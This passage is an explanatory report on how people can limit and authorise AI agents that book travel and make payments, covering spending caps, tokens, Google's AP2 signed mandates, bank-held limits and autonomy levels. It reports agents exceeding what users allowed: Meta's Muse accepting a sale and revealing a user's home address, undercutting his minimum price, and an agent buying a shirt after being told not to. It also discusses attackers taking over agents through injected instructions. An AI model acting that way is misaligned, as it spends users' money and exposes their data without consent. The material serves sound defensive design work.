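To find the mistake, the software needs information that doesn't depend on how the agent read the word, such as the Chicago traveller's flight. The flight lands in Italy on 12 May, so a program can work out that the traveller can't stay in a Florida hotel that night. If the traveller had asked only for a hotel, there would be no flight to check it against, and the error would probably go unnoticed until the traveller read the full address.

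## What can a user authorise in advance?

Before the agent starts, the traveller can limit what it may do, so that a misread request does less damage. This is advance authorisation: permission that the user gives before the agent acts, with limits on what it may buy, spend, change or cancel. A limit works best when a program can check it without interpreting language, so "at most $1,800" is better than "nothing too expensive". The Chicago traveller could set these:

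| Limit | Setting for the Naples trip | Mistake it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per purchase | Flight up to $1,200, hotel up to $750 | One overpriced booking |
| Total amount | $1,800 for everything | Bookings that are affordable separately but not together |
| Number of purchases | One flight booking, one hotel booking | A duplicate reservation |
| Supplier | Any airline, but only hotels in Naples, Italy | A room in Florida |
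| Travel dates | 12 to 16 May | A stay that doesn't match the flight |
| Refundability | Hotel must be refundable | The cheaper nonrefundable rate |
| Expiry | Permission ends after two days | A purchase after the traveller has made other plans |
| Actions | Search, hold and buy, but not change or cancel | A cancellation nobody asked for |

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, gives a similar list for payment agents in general. The list also covers what a payment may be for and whether the agent may pass its authority to another agent.

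An expiry date does little to restrain an agent that could make dozens of purchases in an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, therefore recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If a user withdraws permission, this limits the damage the agent can do before every company relying on that permission finds out, which can take time.

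Permission to hold lets the agent reserve a seat at a given fare while the traveller decides. With hotels, holding and buying are harder to separate. A guest who books a room to pay for on arrival isn't charged that day, but at a nonrefundable rate may still owe money if they cancel. The agent should need permission to buy for any reservation that commits the traveller to pay, even if nothing is charged yet.

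Tight limits also have a drawback, because the traveller has to guess what the agent will need. If the traveller names three acceptable hotels, the agent can't book a better fourth one. South describes this as a conflict with least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the powers its task requires.

### What a budget leaves open

A cap of $1,800 on its own allows most of the mistakes in the table. The $1,050 flight and a $640 room cost $1,690 whether the room is in Italy or Florida, and whether or not the traveller can get a refund.

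Separate caps for the flight and the hotel don't enforce the $1,800 total either. If the fare rises to $1,170, it is still below the $1,200 flight cap, and the $640 room is below the $750 hotel cap, but together they cost $1,810. The traveller could lower the caps to $1,100 and $700, which add up to $1,800. The agent would then have to reject a $1,170 flight even if a suitable room cost $600 and the total was only $1,770. And without a limit on the number of purchases, it could still book the $640 room twice.

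A shared running total avoids these problems. After the agent buys the flight for $1,050, the software subtracts that from $1,800 and allows at most $750 for the room. This can fail if the agent submits both purchases at once, because the software might compare a $1,170 flight and a $640 room separately with the full $1,800 and approve both. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving the money before approving a payment. The flight would then reduce the available amount to $630, and the software would refuse the room. That protects the budget but leaves the traveller with a flight and no room, so the software should check the combined price before approving either purchase.

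The running total also has to include a room that the traveller will pay for on arrival. A limit based on card charges would count only the $1,050 flight and leave $750 available, enough for the agent to book another room.

### Buying and cancelling

A spending limit can't prevent a harmful cancellation, because cancelling usually costs nothing at the time and may produce a refund. A limit wouldn't have prevented the cancellation of Colleen McCarthy's flight home, for example, because Delta refunded her miles and taxes instead of charging her.

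Permission to buy a ticket should not include permission to cancel it. If the Chicago traveller's flight is nonrefundable, an unwanted cancellation could waste up to $1,050 without a new charge appearing on the card. Even a full refund may not cover a replacement ticket if fares have gone up.

Changes to a booking need separate permission, because the agent can spend money and give up a flight in the same step. For example, the traveller could allow date changes that cost up to $100 in total, as long as the new ticket still includes a flight home.

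A user could reasonably let the agent cancel some bookings without asking. If it has reserved a refundable room in the wrong city, the free-cancellation deadline may pass while the traveller is asleep. A narrow permission would cover only rooms that the agent booked itself and could still cancel for a full refund. Even then, the agent should first check that a suitable replacement is available within budget.

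### Instructions and software

A limit stated only in the model's instructions gives no protection if the model fails to follow it. If the agent fails to apply "refundable only" while comparing hotels, nothing else stops it from buying a non-refundable rate. Preferences that a program can't easily check, such as a room on a quiet street, still belong in the instructions.

The agent's own software can enforce firmer limits by checking each offer against a saved list before payment. These checks still work if the model misreads a page or ignores a condition, as long as the list is correct and the model can't bypass them.

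South suggests that an AI system translate the traveller's words into those limits and that conventional software enforce them, so that the agent stays within the limits even if it later misinterprets the request. But the translation can also go wrong, so the traveller should see the limits before the agent starts.

Limits that a user sets in advance are harder to enforce when the agent works through a browser. An agent that uses an approved interface has to send a recognisable command to buy, which software can block, but a browser agent may complete the same purchase by clicking a button labelled "Continue", which software may not recognise as a purchase. South points out that browser agents bypass the controls built into approved interfaces and that websites can hardly distinguish them from the user.

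Meta says it hides payment details from Muse, according to Techlicious. That prevents the model from leaking a card number but doesn't limit what the agent can buy, because the agent can still use other software to pay with that card.

### "Always allow"

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Muse, Meta's AI agent, to handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent accepted an offer without Robb's knowledge and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer arrived late that night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

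Muse offered Robb a choice between one-time permission and "Allow Always", and he picked the latter. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account of the case, explains that this let the agent keep sending buyers messages based on a template. The template included the pickup address Robb had entered. He had expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer.

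Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. That is plausible, and it shows why permission to "send messages" is a poor limit. A message can answer a question about a keyboard, but it can also reveal an address or conclude a sale. A traveller who lets an agent email hotels could have the same problem if the agent replies "yes, please book it". The permission should specify which consequences are allowed, such as sharing an address or accepting a price, and not just which tool the agent may use. Robb said Meta promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly.

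Muse made a different kind of mistake with another item, apparently suggesting to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. Robb had set the right limit, but the agent didn't keep to it. Clearer permission screens would not help with that, but software that compared each offer with his minimum before sending a reply might.

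### Permission from weeks ago

An earlier permission can also override a newer instruction. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, an August article in *Fortune*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders a shirt even though the user asked it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it.

The retailer accepts the purchase because the agent has a standing access token. Many websites use OAuth, which lets a user sign in once and approve an application's access to an account. The application then receives a token, a piece of data it sends with later requests instead of the user's password. If the user approved checkout weeks ago and the token is still valid, the agent can use it to buy the shirt today. The retailer cannot see the instruction "do not buy" because it never left the agent provider's systems.

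The Chicago traveller could have the same problem after linking an account at an online travel agency to book an earlier trip. The instruction "Just show me hotels in Naples" would restrict the model, but the token would still allow purchases. It is safer to give the agent a search-only token by default and issue a purchase token when the traveller approves a purchase. The purchase token should work only once and expire soon after the approval.

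*What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, describes a UK trial of charity donations through a website's chat agent. In the trial, a short-lived token covered a single session and went to a secure payment form, not to the agent. The donor filled in the form and confirmed the details, and the process stopped if the token was missing or invalid. The agent therefore had no donor token to use later. But a donor has to be there to complete the form, so this design wouldn't suit a traveller who wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight.

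### Limits held by the bank

A bank or card issuer can enforce a limit that doesn't depend on the agent provider. If the model chooses a room that exceeds the limit and the agent's software allows the booking, the bank can still decline the payment.

In a sandbox (a supervised trial programme) run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer tested an AI agent that paid for a Papa John's pizza order directly from a customer's bank account. The trial used variable recurring payments, in which a customer authorises a payment company to take repeated payments of different amounts (Tech.eu, *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent*, 2026).

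The customer sets up a mandate once in the bank's app, choosing a maximum for each payment and for each month. The bank checks every payment the agent requests and declines any that exceeds a limit. According to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*, the agent never receives the customer's banking password, and the customer can cancel the mandate at any time. These limits cap what the pizza agent could spend by mistake, whereas Robb's permission let Muse keep sending messages with no apparent limit on what it could agree to.

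The trial tested the agent's ability to pay more than its judgement. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reports that the customers confirmed the order before the agent paid. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) adds that the agent belonged to Papa John's, so it worked for the seller. It didn't have to choose between restaurants or find out whether one offered refunds.

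This type of mandate would also be awkward for the Naples trip, because it names a particular merchant and the traveller doesn't yet know which hotel the agent will choose. TrueLayer's *The three levels of agentic autonomy* acknowledges that the current framework doesn't support a single mandate that covers several merchants or a merchant the customer hasn't named.

TrueLayer nevertheless argues that bank payments suit agents better than cards do. Its policy statement, *Payment choice, not cards by default* (Coulson, 2026), says that when a merchant charges a saved card for recurring payments, the customer's bank doesn't enforce a preset limit. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* similarly contrasts the pizza mandate with Muse, which pays by card.

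TrueLayer, which sells bank payments, compares them with an ordinary saved card. But an issuer can also create a card number that works only once or up to a set amount. Stripe's Link already issues single-use cards for some of Muse's US purchases. In a pilot by Santander and Mastercard, an agent paid within limits that the customer and the bank had set in advance, according to EMARKETER's *Santander, Mastercard complete first AI-executed commerce payment*. Whether the bank enforces a limit matters more than whether the payment uses a card.

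For the hotel, the traveller could give the agent a single-use card number with a $750 cap. It would block an $800 room and a second charge, even if the model and the agent's software both failed. But it would allow the nonrefundable rate, because a payment request normally doesn't include the cancellation terms. The issuer could detect a hotel in Florida from the merchant's country, but not if a US travel agency is the merchant of record for hotels in both countries. If the hotel charges on arrival, the number has to stay valid until 12 May.

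### The seller's checkout

The seller has details about the booking that the bank lacks. A hotel's booking system contains the room's address, dates and cancellation terms, so it could compare them with the traveller's limits before accepting the order. This check would still work if the model picked the wrong room and the agent's software missed the mistake.

Luitel proposes such a check for the shirt. The agent provider turns "find but do not buy" into a rule that other companies' systems can read, and the user approves the rule. The provider signs it digitally so that the retailer can detect later changes. At checkout, the retailer checks the order against the rule and blocks it, even though the agent has a valid access token. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates, provides some of what this requires.

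Sellers would have to adopt the system, and a hotel has less reason than the traveller to turn down a nonrefundable sale. The check also can't catch a destination that the agent provider recorded wrongly, and neither can a lookup after booking.

A seller can't enforce the total budget by itself either. The hotel knows its room costs $640 but not that the flight cost $1,170. The card issuer could add up the charges if both go on the same card, but it doesn't know the refund terms. For the Naples trip, the traveller needs the agent's software to check the whole plan and the bank to cap spending in case that software fails. Ideally, the hotel's checkout would also check the room's terms.

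### When the plan changes

Even a correctly enforced permission can be out of date. A traveller might approve two versions of a trip and later choose one, while the agent still has valid permission to pay for either. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) calculates how much money can go to the wrong recipients in this situation if an attacker takes control of the agent.

In one example, a business has four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The business approves a replacement recipient for each payment but allows the agent to use only one of the replacements. It then decides to replace only the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment service can verify that decision.

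The user could cap the total value of the replacements. The cap would have to be at least 12 units for the agent to be able to replace the largest payment. But an attacker could then send that payment to the old recipient and use the cap for all three 4-unit replacements, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients.

ActWithin allows only one replacement. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the old recipient but can replace only one of the 4-unit payments, so at most 16 units are misdirected. No other rule can do better without more information, because those payments and the two remaining 4-unit originals form a complete plan that the business had approved, and the payment service cannot detect that this plan is no longer current.

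In general, if the plan allows up to $q$ replacements, the largest possible amount of wrong payments is

$$D_q = \max_{I,J}\left(\sum_{i \in I} a_i + \sum_{j \in J} b_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount of an original payment and $b_j$ is the amount of a replacement. $I$ is the set of payments that the attacker sends to the old recipient although the business replaced that recipient, and $J$ is the set of payments that the attacker redirects although the business left them unchanged. The two sets can't overlap, and each contains at most $q$ payments. In the example, $I$ contains only the 12-unit payment and $J$ contains only one of the 4-unit payments.

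The result depends on several assumptions. The business has to list every possible payment exactly, including its recipient and amount, and allow any combination of replacements up to the limit. The attacker may control the agent but can't forge approvals or interfere with the payment service, which keeps one shared count. The calculation covers money sent to the wrong recipients before any refunds, but not how often attacks happen.

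The benefit over an amount cap also varies. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 bank payments, a quarter of them replaceable, limiting the number of replacements reduced the total worst-case loss by 16–17%. In existing test scenarios with their original payment sequences, the reduction was only 2.7%. Zheng and colleagues prove how much risk remains, but they acknowledge that the limit is not new. AP2 already supports budgets and a maximum number of uses, and a correctly configured manual limit gives the same protection.

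When a trip involves two payments, the entire price is still at risk. Suppose the Chicago traveller approves a second flight at $1,050 and a second hotel at $640, allows one replacement, and then chooses the second flight with the original hotel. An attacker could spend $1,690 on the original flight and the second hotel, neither of which the traveller chose. Limiting the dollar amount of replacements instead of their number wouldn't help.

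If the payment service can verify the traveller's current choice before it pays, the worst-case loss in this model falls to zero. A traveller planning a holiday in May can usually wait for this check, although the fare may go up in the meantime, but a business with payments due that day may not be able to.

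## How does a signed mandate show what the user approved?

A hotel or a bank can enforce the traveller's limits only if it has a reliable copy of them. It can't rely on the agent's claim that the traveller agreed, because the agent could be wrong or a criminal could be controlling it. Payment companies are therefore developing mandates, which are records that others can check of what the user allows the agent to buy or pay. One of the most detailed public designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

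### Hashes and signatures

One of the two standard cryptographic tools that AP2 uses is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data such as a hotel's offer. If the price changes from $640 to $641, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second offer with the same hash. Two companies can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they have the same offer.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs the data with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't cover whether the data makes sense, so a signature on a mandate for a hotel in Naples, Florida, is as valid as one for a hotel in Naples, Italy.

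### Five roles and one screen

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and makes the purchase. The merchant offers the product and fulfils the order. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The trusted surface is the screen where the user approves a mandate. It could be part of the agent provider's app, a wallet, the card issuer's app or a web browser. One company can play several roles.

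AP2 is designed for a language model to run the shopping agent, and the merchant and payment companies may use models too. The trusted surface must not use a model, and all checks on mandates must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

The security chapter of AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently stop an attacker from slipping instructions to a language model, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. If a model ran the approval screen, it could show the traveller a refundable room while collecting a signature for a nonrefundable one.

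### Two mandates and two receipts

AP2 splits the user's approval into two parts. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. This split protects privacy because the bank doesn't need the details of the order.

Before a purchase, the merchant signs a description of the order, called the checkout, and both mandates contain the hash of that checkout. A payment mandate for the $640 room therefore can't be used to pay for any other order, even one at the same hotel for the same price.

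Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate states limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, and a closed mandate names one exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies always receive a closed mandate. They also receive the open mandate if the user approved only limits.

After checking the checkout mandate, the merchant returns a signed checkout receipt with the result and, if the order succeeded, an order number. The payment processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate, so the companies can later combine the two mandates and two receipts as evidence in a dispute. The agent still has to look up the booking after a successful receipt.

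### When the user is present

Suppose the Chicago traveller has the phone in hand when the agent finds the $640 refundable room. In AP2's example of this mode, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent puts the room in a cart, and the hotel signs a checkout with the details.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards it can use and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for this order and sends them to the trusted surface.
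4. The trusted surface displays them. The traveller approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the current cart and requests payment.
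7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order and processes the charge.
8. The hotel and the processor return their receipts.

If the hotel raises the price to $700 after step 4, its checkout gets a new hash. The old mandate no longer matches it, so the agent has to ask the traveller for approval again.

According to AP2, an ordinary checkout page could often replace this procedure, because the traveller is there to see the order and press the button.

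AP2 also allows either the traveller's key or the agent provider's key to sign in step 4. The traveller can sign with a key tied to a digital credential from an organisation that the hotel trusts, such as a bank. Alternatively, the agent provider can sign with its own key after its app has obtained the traveller's approval. The second option is simpler because the traveller needs no credential, but the signature is then the provider's statement that the traveller agreed. AP2's sample open mandates use this option.

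Who signed the mandate would matter if the traveller denied having approved the room. A signature from a key that only the traveller's phone could use would be fairly strong evidence against the denial. A signature by the agent provider is weaker evidence, especially if the traveller's complaint is about the provider. AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key where the agent can't reach it, but the hotel has to trust that the provider has done so.

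### When the user is away

A traveller might instead want the agent to book as soon as a suitable room appears, even at three in the morning. Nobody is there to approve the exact order, so the traveller approves limits beforehand:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the traveller wants. It then drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing the limits.
2. The trusted surface displays the limits, the traveller approves them, and the trusted surface signs both open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
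3. The traveller leaves. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs a checkout.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order and signs both with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks that the signature on the open mandate is valid and that the key named there signed the closed one. It then tests the payment against every payment limit and, if they all pass, returns a token.
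6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the hotel, which makes the same checks and tests the order against every checkout limit.
7. The payment processor makes its own checks and processes the charge, and the agent receives the receipts.

The traveller has never approved this room, so the hotel and the credential provider have to check whether it falls within the mandate's limits. Each checks only the part it can see.

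If a party checking the mandate doesn't recognise one of its limits, it has to treat that limit as failed. It can then ask for the traveller to approve the exact purchase. A merchant can also insist on this when the request is too general to match a specific product. Requests for hotel rooms are often general, so an agent that is supposed to book overnight may have to wait until the traveller wakes up.

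### Expiry and reuse

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish. Its sample mandates last one hour. If the traveller wants the agent to watch fares for two days, the mandate has to last that long, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use the mandate until it expires.

An agent could also use a mandate to pay for the same thing twice. Suppose the agent presents its open mandates to one hotel, and the hotel's website stops responding. The hotel may have made the booking but failed to send the receipt. If the agent then presents the same mandates to a second hotel, the traveller may end up with two rooms.

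AP2 therefore forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. If the first hotel doesn't reply, the agent has to find out what happened there before it tries a second, even if a good room at the second hotel sells out in the meantime.

This rule depends mostly on the agent's own software. AP2 requires that software to protect receipts from the language model, and suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may also reject overlapping mandates, but don't have to. They probably should be required to, because a credential provider can see that the agent has asked for two tokens under the same mandate, whereas two hotels can't see each other's orders.

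### The Naples trip as two mandates

In plain words, the traveller would like to sign something like this:

- **Open checkout mandate:** "My agent may buy one round-trip flight from Chicago to Naples, Italy, and one refundable hotel room there, for 12 to 16 May."
- **Open payment mandate:** "My agent may pay for these bookings with this card. It may spend up to $1,200 on the flight and $750 on the hotel, but no more than $1,800 altogether. This permission ends after two days."

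The limits defined in version 0.2 cover only some of this.

| Condition | Can version 0.2 enforce it? |
|---|---|
| One flight and one room | Yes, from a list of specific item numbers |
| Only certain airlines or hotels | Yes, from a list of merchants |
| Hotel in Naples, Italy | Only by listing the hotels or rooms there |
| Travel from 12 to 16 May | No, the date limit applies to the payment and not the stay |
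| Refundable room | No, this needs a new constraint type |
| $1,200 for the flight, $750 for the hotel | Yes, with a separate payment mandate for each |
| A particular card | Yes |
| Permission ends after two days | Yes |
| $1,800 for everything | Yes with one merchant and one checkout, but not reliably with two |
| No changes or cancellations | No, AP2 defines mandates only for checkouts and payments |

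A mandate's list of items suits a shop better than a hotel. In AP2's example, the user will accept red or blue shoes plus one pair of socks, and each product has a number. A mandate can also contain a title such as "Refundable double room, Naples, Italy", but the merchant compares only the numbers.

A hotel could get around this by giving its refundable rate for 12 to 16 May its own item number, which the traveller could then approve. But the agent would have to find the room before the traveller signed, so the mandate wouldn't cover a room that became available overnight.

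AP2 allows new constraint types, which would be a better way to handle destinations, travel dates and refund terms. Whoever defines one has to give it a unique name, a data format and an exact test. A refund constraint could require free cancellation until at least 10 May, and the hotel would compare that date with the deadline in its own signed checkout. This would work only at hotels whose software recognises the new constraint. Other hotels would have to refuse the order or ask the traveller to approve it, which is inconvenient but much better than booking a nonrefundable room without the traveller's knowledge.

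A payment has to be in the same currency as the price limit, so a payment in euros to a hotel in Italy would fail a $750 limit however cheap the room was. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, which makes $750 "75000", but the example beneath the definition has a maximum of "100.50". Developers who read this differently could set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

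### A total across two merchants

Version 0.2 includes a budget, which works as a running total shared across several payments the agent makes under one open payment mandate. Whoever checks the mandate keeps the total.

AP2 ties each open payment mandate to one open checkout mandate so that an attacker can't use it for an unrelated order. This causes a problem when the flight and the hotel come from separate merchants, because they are then separate checkouts. AP2's item test doesn't allow the agent to split a list between two checkouts, so an order for the flight alone would fail because the room was missing. The documentation suggests that a future constraint could allow splitting, but only if its designers find a way to prevent duplicate orders.

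If the traveller left out the list of items and named only the airline and the hotel, the agent could, within the budget, buy anything those two companies sell. It is also unclear whether the agent could make the second payment. The rule against presenting an open mandate again has no exception for a successful first purchase, and AP2 doesn't explain how this fits with its budget for repeated payments.

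Version 0.2 therefore can't reliably enforce both the $1,800 total and the choice of products when the trip involves two merchants. The simplest alternative is to buy the flight and the room in one checkout from an online travel agency that is the merchant of record for both, so an ordinary payment limit covers the total. Otherwise, the traveller has to rely on separate, less flexible caps or on the agent's own software.

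### A live flight booking

On 12 November 2026, four companies announced that an AI agent had booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. Booked AI provided the agent, and Travelport, which connects travel sellers to airlines, supplied the airline's live offer. Mastercard handled the agent's payment, and Basis Theory stored the card details so the agent never saw the card number. The airline was the merchant of record. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the booking as a demonstration rather than a public launch, and reports that the companies didn't disclose the airline, flight or price.

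The Paypers reports that the customer approved the specific booking and amount before payment. Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google, linked that approval to the transaction so that the payment could be checked against it. If the details hadn't matched, the payment would have stopped. The agent would also have needed a new approval for any further purchase.

A Verifiable Intent record combines the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction, according to an article republished by the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 sets out how the user's permission is created and passed between companies, while Verifiable Intent provides the evidence that an issuer, card network or merchant can check for itself. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't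 require it.

The demonstration shows that an agent can buy a ticket through existing airline and payment systems, which the test described in Afar did not show. But the customer was present and approved one exact flight, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how an agent would do if it chose a flight overnight within set limits. It also doesn't show how well the system blocks a purchase that differs from what the customer approved, because this purchase went through.

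Mastercard has also tested a purchase made on instructions given in advance. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live transaction in which an agent bought coffee using Verifiable Intent. This is closer to an open mandate, but buying coffee involves no travel dates, refund deadline or linked purchase from another merchant.

### Standards and rival protocols

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance as starting points for a shared standard. The Alliance, best known for the passkeys that replace passwords, announced the contributions on 28 April 2026 (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A payments working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the specifications. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents and how websites can recognise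 those agents.

FIDO does not appear to have published a finished specification for agents by mid-November. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, also wants certification, so companies can show that their products follow the standard. Certification could help in particular with the trusted surface, the screen where the user gives approval, because a hotel cannot inspect that screen in someone else's app.

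EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for comment. The framework would give the companies involved in a card payment a way to find out what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that speakers at FIDO's 2026 conference described an industry that has ideas about how to deliver evidence but hasn't settled what evidence to require.

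Merchants can no longer assume that a customer is present on their website, according to another article republished by the FIDO Alliance. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this problem. In the version that Visa published in October 2025, the agent signs its requests to the merchant's website so that the merchant can tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot. The signature identifies the agent, but on its own it doesn't prove that the traveller asked for a refundable room.

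OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to connect ChatGPT to merchants' checkouts. After the user confirms an order, the merchant can receive a payment token that works only for that merchant and only up to a maximum amount. The token proves that the merchant may take the payment but, unlike AP2's open mandate, it isn't a signed list of the user's conditions.

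American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the framework turns them into a token that the agent uses to obtain a payment credential. The main difference from current systems, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, is that the issuer learns what the customer wants before the agent buys anything. The framework had no live integrations when ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) appeared later that month.

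These systems overlap, but they aren't direct substitutes. A hotel might use Visa's protocol to recognise the agent and a signed mandate to check the order. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on one effort to make the systems work together. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Until the systems work together, a traveller's limits may be enforceable at some hotels but not others.

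### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows what the user approved, or what the agent provider vouches for, but not whether the agent chose well. If the agent proposes a nonrefundable room and the traveller approves it, the hashes match, the signatures are valid and every company's check succeeds.

AP2's FAQ presents signed proof of intent as protection against an agent that makes things up and buys the wrong product. That protection works if the agent departs from what the user signed. But the agent also drafts the mandate, and if it confuses Naples, Florida, with Naples, Italy, and the user signs the draft, the checks will enforce the mistake.

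Limits don't ensure a good choice either. With a $750 cap, the agent can still pick a noisy $740 room when a better one costs $640. Tests have also found that outsiders can manipulate an agent's choice before anyone signs. AP2 leaves this risk in place and relies on the user's limits to contain the damage, so an open mandate with only a price cap gives very little protection. Some wishes can't be written as limits. American Express says instructions such as "best" and "really nice" may be too subjective for its planned protection against agent errors.

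The signature also can't show that the user understood the order. AP2's sample approval screen, for a $150 rabbit, shows the merchant's name, the product, the quantity, the price and the total. A similar screen for the hotel might show one room for $640, but not the city or the refund terms. The traveller's signature would still cover the hash of the whole checkout, including any cancellation policy the hotel had put in it. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but that is only true if the screen displayed all the important terms.

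Developers can add fields to the screen, but more detail and more requests for approval may make people stop reading. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work at the US standards agency NIST, warned the FIDO conference about "consent exhaustion". For the Naples hotel, the full address and the cancellation deadline should be next to the price, so that a traveller who looks at the screen for only five seconds will still see them.

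## When should the agent stop and ask?

A traveller can approve every purchase or let the agent buy anything within limits set earlier. Approving every purchase requires a confirmation step, where the agent must stop until the traveller agrees to a stated action. This gives the traveller a last chance to catch a mistake before paying, such as a room in the wrong place, and to apply preferences the limits don't cover, such as a dislike of 6 a.m. departures. But the traveller has to be available, and the fare may rise before they answer.

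An agent that acts within limits can book a cheap fare in seconds. Software also applies a limit as strictly to the fiftieth purchase as to the first, whereas a person may lose concentration. But the traveller finds out about a mistake only after paying for it.

Many people say they want to approve an agent's payments. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports the company's own survey of UK consumers, in which 45% picked approval of every payment as a condition for trusting an agent, the most common choice. In the same research, 64% were open to AI managing their recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval. A survey of more than 5,000 people for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that only a fifth were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals set in advance. The wording probably explains part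 of the gap between the 64% and the fifth, since the 64% includes people who would insist on approving each payment.

GoCardless, which sells payment services and would benefit from wider acceptance of agents, expects people to relax as they get used to them, as they did with contactless cards. Respondents to its survey were far more comfortable with AI pausing or cancelling existing payments than setting up new ones. Acting on that preference could be expensive in travel, where an unwanted cancellation can lose the whole fare.

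### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's survey was part of a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, sets out five levels of autonomy and names each one after the human's role:

| Level | Human's role | Example from Mills | The Naples trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI explains an account's features | The agent explains the fare rules |
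| 2 | Collaborator | AI and the customer compare savings products together | The agent and the traveller narrow down the hotels together |
| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences | The agent plans the trip and asks whether the flight should be refundable |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer for approval | The agent fills in the booking and the traveller approves it |
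| 5 | Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and keeps a log | The agent books within limits and the traveller reads the log |

A traveller who approves every purchase is at level 4, and one who only sets limits is at level 5. Mills argues that level 5 raises harder problems of consent, accountability and redress, because the human no longer makes each decision.

The levels describe tasks better than whole agents. Mills expects financial firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter a lot to the customer. By that logic, the Chicago traveller could let the agent reserve a refundable room at level 5 and book a nonrefundable flight at level 4.

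### What an interruption is worth

A simple rule for deciding when to ask compares the likely loss with the nuisance of a question. The agent should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent has made a mistake, $L$ is what the mistake would cost, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting the user.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has picked the wrong flight, and that the traveller would lose the full $1,050 if it has. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,050, or $21. If the traveller would pay $2 to avoid the time and annoyance of an interruption, the agent should ask. The same 2% risk on a $20 taxi is an expected loss of 40 cents, which is less than $2, so the agent should book the taxi without asking.

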